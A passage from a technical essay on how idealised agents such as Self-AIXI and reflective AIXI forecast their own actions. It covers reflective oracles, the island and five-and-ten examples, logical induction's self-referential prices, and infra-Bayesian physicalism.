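Meulemans and colleagues prove that if such agents have a grain of truth, their play in a repeated game approaches a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, each agent does what is best given its beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. They also show that reflective oracles, or an alternative oracle called the Reflective Universal Inductor, can provide the grain of truth.

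Cooperation between copies is an equilibrium of this kind but not a Nash equilibrium, because a Nash equilibrium holds the other player's strategy fixed. But if the players also have to learn the rules of the game, an agent with separate beliefs can reach cooperation too, and it only has to believe that its environment copies its moves. This belief is wrong about causes, but nothing in the history of play contradicts it.

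Subjective equilibrium is also a weak standard when agents don't know their rewards in advance. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in that case, any set of deterministic policies, however bad, is an equilibrium for some set of beliefs. As with the dogmatic priors described earlier, a false belief may keep an agent from taking the actions that would test it.

### Sink or swim

An agent that forecasts its own actions can make this kind of mistake about itself. Wyeth illustrates it with an example suggested by a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent on one island wants to reach another. It is an excellent swimmer, so the sensible plan is to jump in and swim, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown.

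To put numbers on this, suppose every step on the first island pays 0.5, including the step in which the agent jumps. Every step after that pays 1 if it swims and 0 if it sinks. With the weights of all future rewards scaled to add up to 1, staying is worth 0.5, swimming 1 and sinking 0. Let $q$ be the probability with which the agent forecasts that it would swim. A jump is then worth

$$(1-\gamma)\times 0.5+\gamma q,$$

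which is above 0.5 only if $q$ is above 1/2. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $q=0.4$, jumping is worth 0.41, so the agent stays.

If the agent jumped, it would swim, because in the water it would compare a value of 1 with a value of 0. But it never jumps, and it can't learn that it would swim by staying on the island. Suppose two policies in its class both jump with probability 0.01 at each step, after which the first swims and the second sinks. Each step on the island multiplies both policies' weights by 0.99, so the odds between them never change. The agent always forecasts correctly that it will stay, and it has a grain of truth, yet it earns 0.5 when it could have earned almost twice as much.

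If AIXI knew this world, it would jump into the water, because it plans to swim and assumes that it will follow its plan. That assumption is correct in this case, but it also leads AIXI to walk into the irradiated room. Self-reflective AIXI does not make this assumption, so it stays out of the room but may also stay out of the water.

### The condition on actions not taken

The example breaks the second assumption, which Catt and colleagues call *sensible off-policy*, in their theorem. Let $\Delta$ be the best expected reward still possible minus the expected reward if the agent behaves as it forecasts. The assumption requires that, from some time on, the expected value of $\Delta$ after the action that makes it largest is at most $1+\alpha$ times its average after the actions the agent takes, for some $\alpha$ with $1+\alpha<1/\gamma$.

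Catt and colleagues need this condition to extend a guarantee about one step to the whole future. If the best single action improves on the forecast behaviour by less than $\beta$ on average, the condition keeps the average total shortfall below $\beta/(1-\gamma(1+\alpha))$. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.001$, the bound is about 0.018.

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $q=0.4$, the best plan after another step on the island is worth 0.95 and the forecast behaviour 0.5, so $\Delta$ is 0.45. In the water, the best plan is worth 1 and the forecast behaviour 0.4, so $\Delta$ is 0.6. The ratio of the second $\Delta$ to the first is 1.33, but the condition requires it to be below 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The same calculation shows that the condition fails for every discount factor if $q$ is below 1/2, so in this world it amounts to assuming that the agent already trusts itself to swim.

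Catt and colleagues conjectured that their condition holds for Self-AIXI except in some exotic classes. Meulemans and colleagues disprove this for the standard class. For any fixed number of planning steps, they construct a computable environment and a universal machine for which an agent with a Solomonoff prior never converges to the best response to its own beliefs. The result holds with any oracle or none, even though the agent has a grain of truth. Because they choose the machine to produce the failure, the theorem does not show how common such failures are for less contrived priors.

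They also show that the condition becomes unnecessary if the agent plans further ahead as time goes on. An agent that optimizes two actions before relying on its self-forecast would jump, because it would evaluate the plan "jump, then swim". If the crossing took ten strokes and the agent could give up before each one, it would have to optimize eleven actions. If the number of optimized actions keeps growing, it will eventually be enough for a channel of any width, which no fixed number can be.

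Longer plans bring back the robot's problem, however. When the robot optimizes two actions, it gives the plan "enter the room, then move carefully" a value of 1 and ignores its forecast that it will probably be careless. The theorem on growing horizons doesn't rule this out, because it compares the agent to a best response that also assumes control over every later action.

### A broken theorem about self-trust

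Wyeth tried to keep the one-step rule and add self-trust. In his theorem, the environment is deterministic and the agent assigns probability at least $1-\delta$ to the truth about its environment and its own decision rule. According to the theorem, if $\delta$ is small enough, the agent's expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The idea is that an agent should end up with a good overall plan if it picks the best next action and correctly expects to keep doing so.

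Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken and doubts that it is true as stated. The gap is in his first lemma, which replaces the agent's estimate of future reward with a series of maximizations over later actions. This is valid only if the agent doesn't underestimate the value of actions it would not take, and self-trust doesn't guarantee this.

The island shows how the proof fails. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.99 to the true hypothesis that its actions follow its decision rule. It gives the remaining 0.01 to a faulty self that jumps half the time and then almost always sinks. There are two consistent possibilities:

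- The rule says "stay". The true hypothesis then gives a jump probability zero, so jumping would refute it and leave only the faulty self. The agent therefore expects to drown if it jumps, and the rule does say "stay".
- The rule says "jump". Jumping then raises the weight of the true hypothesis to about 0.995, and that hypothesis forecasts a swim. A jump is worth about 0.95, and the rule does say "jump".

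Raising the weight to 0.9999 doesn't remove the first possibility. However much the agent trusts itself, it can still believe that only a faulty version of itself would jump. A reflective oracle may give either answer. Wyeth suggests that *cooperative oracles*, reflective oracles chosen to lead to better outcomes, might repair the theorem, but he has not proved that they would.

### The five-and-ten problem

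The agent on the island rejects an action because it expects something bad to follow. An agent that knows too much about its own behaviour can form such an expectation even in a trivial choice. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that can take either a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill and cares only about money.

Suppose the agent knows its own source code. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get $x$, and if I take the 10, I get $y$", and takes the option with the higher payoff in the first such statement it proves. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". If the agent proves $P$ first, it takes the 5. The first half of $P$ is then true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.

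The agent can follow this reasoning too, so it can prove that if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, any statement about which the agent can prove this is itself provable. So a proof of $P$ exists, and if the search finds it before a proof of the sensible statement, the agent takes the \$5.

An agent that reasons with probabilities has a similar problem. If it is certain that it will take the 5, the probability of any reward given that it takes the 10 is zero divided by zero. Meulemans and colleagues exclude this by requiring a *grain of uncertainty*, or full support, which means that the mixture gives every finite history a positive probability. A mixture meets this requirement if it includes one universe that produces actions and percepts at random. Wyeth points out that a mixture over all programs with a reflective oracle always meets it, even after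 the agent has read its own source code. He leaves open what happens when learning brings the probability of an action close to zero.

Full support guarantees that the agent has an expectation about the 10, but not that the expectation is sensible. Suppose the agent believes that in each round it has a one-in-a-million chance of deliberately taking the 10 and keeping it, and a five-in-a-million chance of grabbing the 10 because of a hardware fault, after which a guard confiscates the money. Given that it takes the 10, the probability that a fault caused it is 5/6. The agent therefore values taking the 10 at only about \$1.67, so it takes the 5. It would do the same if both events were a thousand times rarer, because the expected value depends only on the ratio of their probabilities.

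If the agent takes the 10 only in the random universe, then on taking it the agent would conclude that everything it had ever seen was a coincidence. If the possible rewards are \$0, \$1, \$5 and \$10, its expected reward would be \$4. A Solomonoff prior also contains simple universes in which the agent takes the 5 for a while and then takes the 10 and keeps it. Whether these outweigh the faults and the coincidences depends on the prior and on the evidence so far.

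When an agent is certain of its action, Meulemans and colleagues define the expected values of its other actions using a sequence of beliefs that have full support and approach the agent's final belief. Different sequences can lead to different choices, even when the final belief is the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose an agent is certain that both players will cooperate. If the only alternative in the sequence of beliefs is that both defect, then defecting is worth 1 and the agent cooperates. If the only alternative is that the agent alone defects, then defecting is worth 3 and the agent defects.

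Forced exploration solves the problem with the bills. If the agent is forced to take each bill at least once every hundred rounds, it soon learns that taking the 10 yields \$10. Wyeth uses an assumption of this kind to prove that self-reflective AIXI's estimates converge to the correct values when interference sometimes changes its actions. But an action can have a different outcome when it is forced than when the agent chooses it. If two copies are cooperating and chance occasionally makes one of them defect, the other usually still cooperates. Each copy then learns that defecting yields 3 and starts choosing to defect.

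### Does deliberation exclude prediction?

Some philosophers think that an agent should not forecast its present choice. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argues that a decision theory should contain no probabilities for the acts under consideration. A person choosing between acts needs to know what each would lead to and how much he would like the result. He then picks the act whose result he would like best, however probable that choice was.

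Levi, in essays collected in *The Covenant of Reason* (1997), defends a similar view under the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. Someone who deliberates must regard each of his options as open. If he is certain that he will choose rationally and has worked out which option is best, he must also be certain that he won't take the others. They are then no longer options for him, so the advice to choose the best one rules nothing out.

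Both also appeal to betting. Suppose someone values eating porridge \$2 more than eating prunes. He would pay up to \$1 for a ticket that pays \$1 if he eats porridge, since he can make sure it wins. He would also pay up to \$3 for a ticket that pays \$5 if he eats prunes, because the prize is worth \$3 more to him than the better breakfast he gives up. If these prices measured his probabilities, he would assign 1 to porridge and 0.6 to prunes, which add up to more than 1.

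Joyce (2002), in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions*, replies that this argument relies on a flawed way of measuring belief, which is to look at the bets a person would take. Betting on his own act changes what the person wants to do, so the bets can't reveal what he expected to do without them. Joyce agrees that beliefs about one's own acts don't help to justify a choice, but he thinks they are needed to explain how a decision causes an action. In his view such beliefs are self-fulfilling. Someone who decides to eat porridge comes to believe that he will, and this belief helps cause him to eat it.

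In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek holds that a rational person can assign probabilities to their options while still deciding between them. He rejects the main arguments against this view.

Wyeth applies Levi's slogan to AIXI, which plans its actions but doesn't predict them. Self-AIXI and self-reflective AIXI use a reflective oracle to do both. They assign consistent probabilities to their own actions and still choose by comparing expected rewards. So planning and predicting one's own actions are logically compatible, at least for these ideal agents. Levi's argument has less force against them because full support prevents them from ever being certain they will reject an option.

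Spohn's claim that the probability of an act plays no role in the choice is half right for self-reflective AIXI. Dividing the probability of taking the \$10 by a thousand under every hypothesis leaves the value of taking it unchanged. But the relative probabilities that different hypotheses assign to the act matter, because they determine what the agent would infer from taking the bill. Spohn later developed *dependency equilibria*, in which players' actions may depend on one another, and Meulemans and colleagues build on them.

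Joyce's self-fulfilling beliefs correspond to the two possibilities on the island. Whether the agent expects to stay or to jump and swim, it has a reason to do what it expects, so its belief comes true. But an agent that expects to stay misses out on almost half of the reward it could have had.

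## What a computer without an oracle can know about itself

The self-forecasting agents in the previous section consult a reflective oracle, which no program can compute. A real robot has only an ordinary computer. How much of the oracle's benefit it can recover depends on whether its computing time has a limit.

### Stopping the search early

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so an ordinary computer can run a program whose guesses converge to the oracle's answers. Leike and colleagues compare such a program to an *anytime algorithm*, which gives a preliminary answer whenever it is stopped. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the whole agent, reflective AIXI, also has an anytime algorithm, which makes some random choices. They think this suggests an effective way to approximate AIXI.

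This is better than the known results for AIXI's exact choices, but the advantage shrinks if nearly optimal choices are enough, because a nearly optimal version of AIXI is also limit-computable.

The user of such a program has no sign that an answer has settled. At stage $k$, the search for the oracle has tested its answers to the first $k$ queries by running programs for only $k$ steps. Suppose a robot stops at stage $k$ and acts on the stored answers. Another program could repeat the search up to stage $k$, look up the stored answer to whether it will itself output 1 with probability above 1/2, and do the opposite. If this question is among the first $k$, the stored answer is wrong. The tests at stage $k$ could not have caught the error, because the program needs more than $k$ steps to produce its output. A later stage would correct the answer, but a different program could then repeat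 the longer search and do the opposite of its answer.

The robot's own computer has the same property, even if it doesn't act against a prediction. It runs the search up to stage $k$ before it acts, so no test at stage $k$ runs long enough to reach the robot's action. A hypothesis can describe the robot as a much shorter program that queries an oracle, but the robot's circuits carry out the search instead. The stored answers about programs that run as long as the search are guesses.

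### More computing power does not close the gap

Wyeth and Hutter say the main limitation of reflective AIXI is that it is still a model of intelligence with unlimited computing power. They also say it is unclear how the model treats an agent that repeatedly improves its own design.

A stronger objection is that the idealization doesn't carry over to computers with large but finite resources. The predictor in the second section ran up to two million programs for a thousand steps each, or up to two billion steps per symbol. A hypothesis about a world that contains this predictor must compute the result of a two-billion-step calculation in a thousand steps. If every program gets a million steps, the predictor needs two trillion, and the hypothesis is still short by a factor of two million. Allowing longer programs increases the factor. Adding ordinary computing power therefore doesn't reduce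 the shortfall. An oracle removes it because a query counts as a single step, however long the calculation it replaces.

An oracle also makes it too easy to predict a more capable agent, because any agent with a reflective oracle can look up the probabilities of another agent's actions. A weak chess player who could look up a grandmaster's moves this way could play as well as the grandmaster. A theory of real players has to explain how someone can expect the grandmaster to win without knowing which moves he will make.

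An agent with a model of itself arguably only has to predict something as capable as itself. That would remove the problem of the chess player, but the factor of two million would remain, because each hypothesis gets only a small share of the agent's time.

Self-prediction may still be possible despite the shortfall, because an agent's behaviour may allow shortcuts like the one in Laplace's rule. The objection is also consistent with Wyeth and Hutter's claim, which is about computability, not the amount of computation required. But the approximation is useful for self-knowledge only if the answers about the agent's own computer stop changing early, and limit-computability gives no reason to expect that.

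### Oracles for short programs

A forum post, *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, describes an oracle that has to be accurate only about programs that finish soon enough, though "soon enough" is difficult to define.

Suppose each program receives a number $n$, and the oracle has to be accurate about every program whose running time is at most some fixed polynomial in $n$. A program could then simulate a long calculation for $n$ steps and, if the calculation hasn't finished, ask the oracle what this same program would output for $2^n$. Writing down $2^n$ takes only about $n$ steps, so every program in the chain stays within its own limit. If $n$ starts at 10, the next value is 1024, and the one after that has 309 digits. The oracle would therefore have to be accurate about every calculation that ever ends, and no program can compute such an oracle.

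The remedy is for the first program to set a single limit for the whole chain. Every later program must keep both its running time and the length of its queries within that limit. If any of them exceeds it, the oracle may answer anything. Only finitely many queries fit within the limit, so the oracle is computable, much like the earlier oracles for finite sets of queries.

Even with this restriction, the oracle is powerful. Another post, *bounded oracle induction*, uses one to decide whether any assignment of true and false to 20 variables satisfies a given formula. A short program picks an assignment at random and outputs 1 if the formula is true. If at least one assignment works, the program outputs 1 with probability at least $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, and otherwise it never outputs 1. The robot queries the oracle at a threshold of $2^{-21}$, which lies between the probabilities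 in the two cases, so the answer is definite. Nobody knows a fast general method for such problems on an ordinary computer.

The oracle can also solve any problem that can be solved within a given amount of memory, however long the solution takes. Each program in a chain does a few steps and passes the intermediate result to the next program through its query.

An ordinary computer would need a huge amount of computation to replace the oracle. If queries may be up to 100 bits long, there are about $2.5\times10^{30}$ of them, and their answers depend on one another. The liar argument also applies. If a program well within the limit could calculate the oracle's answers, a slightly longer program within the limit could calculate the answer about itself and do the opposite. The machine that supplies the answers is therefore too slow to be among the programs that the oracle covers. A robot with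 such a device could forecast its own choices by treating the device as a basic part of physics, but it couldn't derive the device's answers from the device's circuits. This is the same obstacle that AIXI faced, but between two finite machines.

The theory is also unfinished. The first post says that one can probably build a reflective version of AIXI*tl*, Hutter's variant of AIXI with limits on the length and running time of programs, but does not build it. A reader commented that the proof that the oracles exist did not seem rigorous, though he expected it to work.

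### Prices for unproved sentences

Another approach assigns probabilities to the results of long calculations instead of giving exact answers. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language and revises them as it runs. Some of these sentences are about the algorithm's own probabilities.

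*Logical Induction* treats a probability as a price. A share in a sentence pays \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and on each day $n$ the market sets a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ for every sentence $\phi$. A theorem prover releases proofs over time. The traders are programs that run in polynomial time and choose their trades based on the current prices. A trader *exploits* the market if, across all outcomes that the proofs so far have not ruled out, its potential profit grows without limit while its potential loss stays bounded. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

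To meet this criterion, on day $n$ the algorithm takes the first $n$ traders on a list, limits their budgets and combines them into a single trader, giving less weight to the later ones. It then searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The total gain over all days therefore stays below \$1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, provided each trade changes continuously with the prices.

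### A sentence about its own price

Choose a number $p$ between 0 and 1, and for each day $n$ let $\chi_n$ be the sentence "the price of $\chi_n$ on day $n$ is below $p$". Kurt Gödel's diagonal lemma, which does for sentences what Kleene's theorem does for programs, shows that such sentences exist. With $p=0.80$, a price of 79 cents makes the sentence true and the share worth \$1. A price of 80 cents makes it false and the share worthless. Any price therefore looks wrong once it is known. The paradox-resistance theorem states that

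$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n)=p.$$

The price must converge to 80 cents, because otherwise one of two traders could exploit the market. If the price were 70 cents or less on infinitely many days, the sentence would be true on each of those days, and a trader that bought one share would eventually gain at least 30 cents. The trader would wait until the theorem prover had confirmed the gain before buying again, so it would never risk more than 70 cents, and its profit would grow without limit. If the price were instead 90 cents or more on infinitely many days, those sentences would be false, and a trader that sold one share at a time would keep at least 90 cents on each sale. The same argument works for any margin in place of 10 cents.

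The prices end up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell whether a given price is above or below 80 cents. As the days pass, the proportion of these sentences that are true keeps returning to about 80 per cent. A reflective oracle has a similar solution for a liar program at threshold $p$, which outputs 1 with probability $p$, but the oracle needs random answers and a logical inductor does not. Each of the inductor's prices is a definite number and each sentence is either true or false, yet no efficient method can find a bias in the prices.

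Continuity plays the same role here as random answers at equality did for the oracle. If a trader could buy at every price below 80 cents and sell at every other price, it would trade at every price. Because its trades must change gradually with the price, there is a price at which it neither buys nor sells.

The second section proved that every computable predictor, including a logical inductor, has an inverting world. For $p=1/2$, the truth values of the sentences $\chi_n$ form a computable sequence, but the market's prices for them stay near 50 cents. A program that recalculated each day's price could predict the whole sequence. The theorem still holds because that program is too slow to be a trader. If each day's prices took only polynomial time to calculate, a trader could check whether the price was above or below 50 cents, buy only when the sentence was true, and make unlimited profits.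 So a logical inductor has to be slower than every trader whose patterns it is sure to learn.

### What the market learns about itself, and when

A logical inductor learns to answer questions about its own state accurately when they are not paradoxical. For example, for each day $n$ there is a sentence "the price of $\phi$ on day $n$ is above 70 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the price of $\phi$ is 75 cents on these days, the prices of the sentences tend to \$1, and if it is 65 cents, they tend to zero. The result excludes only prices of $\phi$ very close to 70 cents, and the excluded range shrinks over time.

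Similar results hold for the market's future prices. In the long run, the market's probability for a sentence, given that the sentence's later price will be above 95 cents, is at least about 95 per cent. For paradoxical sentences, this conditional probability can differ from the later price. If the later price of "my later price is below 50 cents" is exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false, so the market's probability for it, given that price, is near zero.

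These guarantees apply only in the long run. One could set every price on day 23 to zero, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor. No program can calculate, for every provable sentence and every level below \$1, a day after which the sentence's price stays above that level. Such a program would let us decide which sentences are provable, because the price of a sentence that has no proof converges to less than \$1. The user of a logical inductor therefore knows as little about when to trust it as the user of a limit-computation, although each day's prices take only a finite calculation.

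The algorithm finds its prices by trying one list after another, which takes an enormous amount of computation. For 20 sentences priced in whole cents, there are about $10^{40}$ possible lists, and the algorithm has to check each one it tries against up to a million combinations of true and false. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and do not intend the method for practical use.

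### From forecasting an act to choosing it

If a robot has the text of its own program, the statement "given today's observation, my program outputs *left*" is a sentence of arithmetic, and the market gives it a price. If the robot's program always outputs "left" on a certain kind of observation, and another, efficient program can list these observations, then the price of each new sentence on the day it is listed tends to \$1 as the list goes on. This holds even if the robot's program takes far longer to finish. So an ordinary computer can forecast its own acts from a description of its circuits, though only approximately and after an unknown delay. A robot that goes left exactly when the market's price for "left" is below 50 cents behaves like the sentence $\chi_n$ with $p=1/2$, and the market's forecast of its action tends to 50 per cent.

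Choosing an act on this basis is harder. To compare "left" with "right", a robot that will go left has to work out what would happen if its program output "right", and that supposition contradicts arithmetic. In 1993, a mathematician could sensibly discuss what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Once the theorem was proved, anything could be derived from that supposition. A logical inductor may have sensible prices for such suppositions before they are disproved, but nobody has proved that it does. When a sentence has a price of zero, Garrabrant and colleagues define the probability of everything else given that sentence as 1. If the robot is certain that it won't take the \$10 bill, then "I end up with \$10" and "I end up with nothing" both have probability 1 given that it does.

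They list this as an open problem. They also note that their algorithm can't focus its computation on the questions that matter for a decision.

*Bounded oracle induction* rebuilds the market with a bounded reflective oracle. A trader spreads \$1 over the possible worlds, and its payment is the probability it gave to the actual world divided by the market's probability for that world. For example, suppose the market gives a sentence a probability of 1/2. A trader that spreads its \$1 over only the worlds in which the sentence is true, in proportion to the market's probabilities, gets \$2 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. This is the same as buying two shares at 50 cents each. The market is a program that picks a trader at random, giving more weight to those with small budgets, and uses the oracle to query its own probabilities.

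According to the post, no trader within the time limit can exploit this market. Whether it has all the other properties of a logical inductor depends on a conjecture. The construction shows how closely the two theories are related, but its oracle still has to be stronger than the traders.

### The Reflective Universal Inductor

Meulemans and colleagues use "inductor" to mean something else. Their Reflective Universal Inductor is the alternative oracle described earlier, which answers questions only about one mixture over programs that use the same oracle.

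With the inductor, an agent's hypothesis class includes every computable universe as well as universes that contain agents like itself. A hypothesis can model the agent's circuits and query the inductor for the forecasts they act on, as long as the physics of the universe it describes includes the inductor.

The Reflective Universal Inductor is a different ideal, but an ordinary computer still can't run it. If a program could calculate the inductor's forecasts, the inverting world for those forecasts would be an ordinary computable universe and so would be in the class, which the second section showed to be impossible.

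Meulemans and colleagues see a resemblance between embedded Bayesian agents and some existing AI agents that run on foundation models, which are large networks trained to continue recorded sequences. Like an embedded Bayesian agent, these models predict actions and percepts together. But developers typically use the predictive model only as a starting point for training the policy, and the theorems don't apply to a network that has no guarantee of a grain of truth.

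### Hypotheses that leave things open

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis must assign a probability to everything that could happen, including whatever the agent's own computer does. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, drops this requirement. Wyeth and Hutter consider it a more extreme departure from AIXI's framework and leave it out of their analysis.

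In this theory a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. In the earlier example, where every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, one hypothesis is the set of all distributions that obey this rule, with no restriction on the odd-numbered bits. The world's true distribution only has to be in the set. A robot could also assume that its chips fail above a certain temperature and assume nothing else about them.

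The agent judges each option by its worst expected result over the set. Suppose the set contains every probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.6. A ticket that pays \$1 if it rains is then worth 30 cents, and one that pays \$1 if it stays dry is worth 40 cents. The agent would prefer a certain 45 cents to either ticket.

The name includes "physicalism" because each hypothesis expresses beliefs about mathematics and physics together. Formally, a hypothesis is a set of distributions over pairs $(\gamma,\phi)$, where $\gamma$ is a complete list of which program produces which output and $\phi$ is a physical state of the universe. An operation called the *bridge transform* uses such a hypothesis to work out which computations the universe runs.

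Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical state depends on the program's output. For example, a program might output 0 or 1, and under one hypothesis a lamp is on if the output is 1 and off if it is 0. Under another hypothesis, the lamp is on in either case. Only the first universe has to run the program. If the agent already knew that the output was 1, the lamp would be on under both hypotheses, and they would no longer differ. The theory therefore requires the agent to be uncertain about the outputs of programs, in a way that a single probability distribution cannot express.

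The agent locates itself in the world by checking on which inputs the universe runs the agent's source code. Its hypotheses don't need a special place where actions enter from outside. To evaluate a policy, the agent supposes that its source code follows the policy and looks at the physical worlds consistent with this.

Such an agent reasons from a supposed output of its own program to the state of the world, rather than deriving its action from physics. The theory requires it to be uncertain about its own future behaviour, because otherwise it could not meaningfully suppose that it does something else. This is close to Levi's view that someone who deliberates must regard each option as open.

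The guarantees are modest so far. The original presentation covers finite sets of programs and physical states and establishes basic mathematical properties, but it gives no improved bound on how much an agent loses while it learns. It also defines ideal behaviour without an efficient way to calculate it. With ten programs that each output one bit, there are 1,024 possible lists $\gamma$. Beliefs about which computations the universe runs concern sets of these lists, of which there are about $10^{308}$.

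The most serious objection is that the theory restricts what the agent can want. It requires that running more computations never makes an outcome worse, setting aside what those computations output. An agent that cares only about its experiences of a red room and a green room must therefore value having both at least as much as having one, and having one at least as much as having neither. Death is the worst possible outcome for a selfish agent of this kind, so it would never drop an anvil on its head to escape a bad future, as AIXI might if it expected only negative rewards. But people can easily imagine lives that are worse than death, and Kosoy knows of no way to fit such preferences into the theory without accepting some strange philosophical conclusion.
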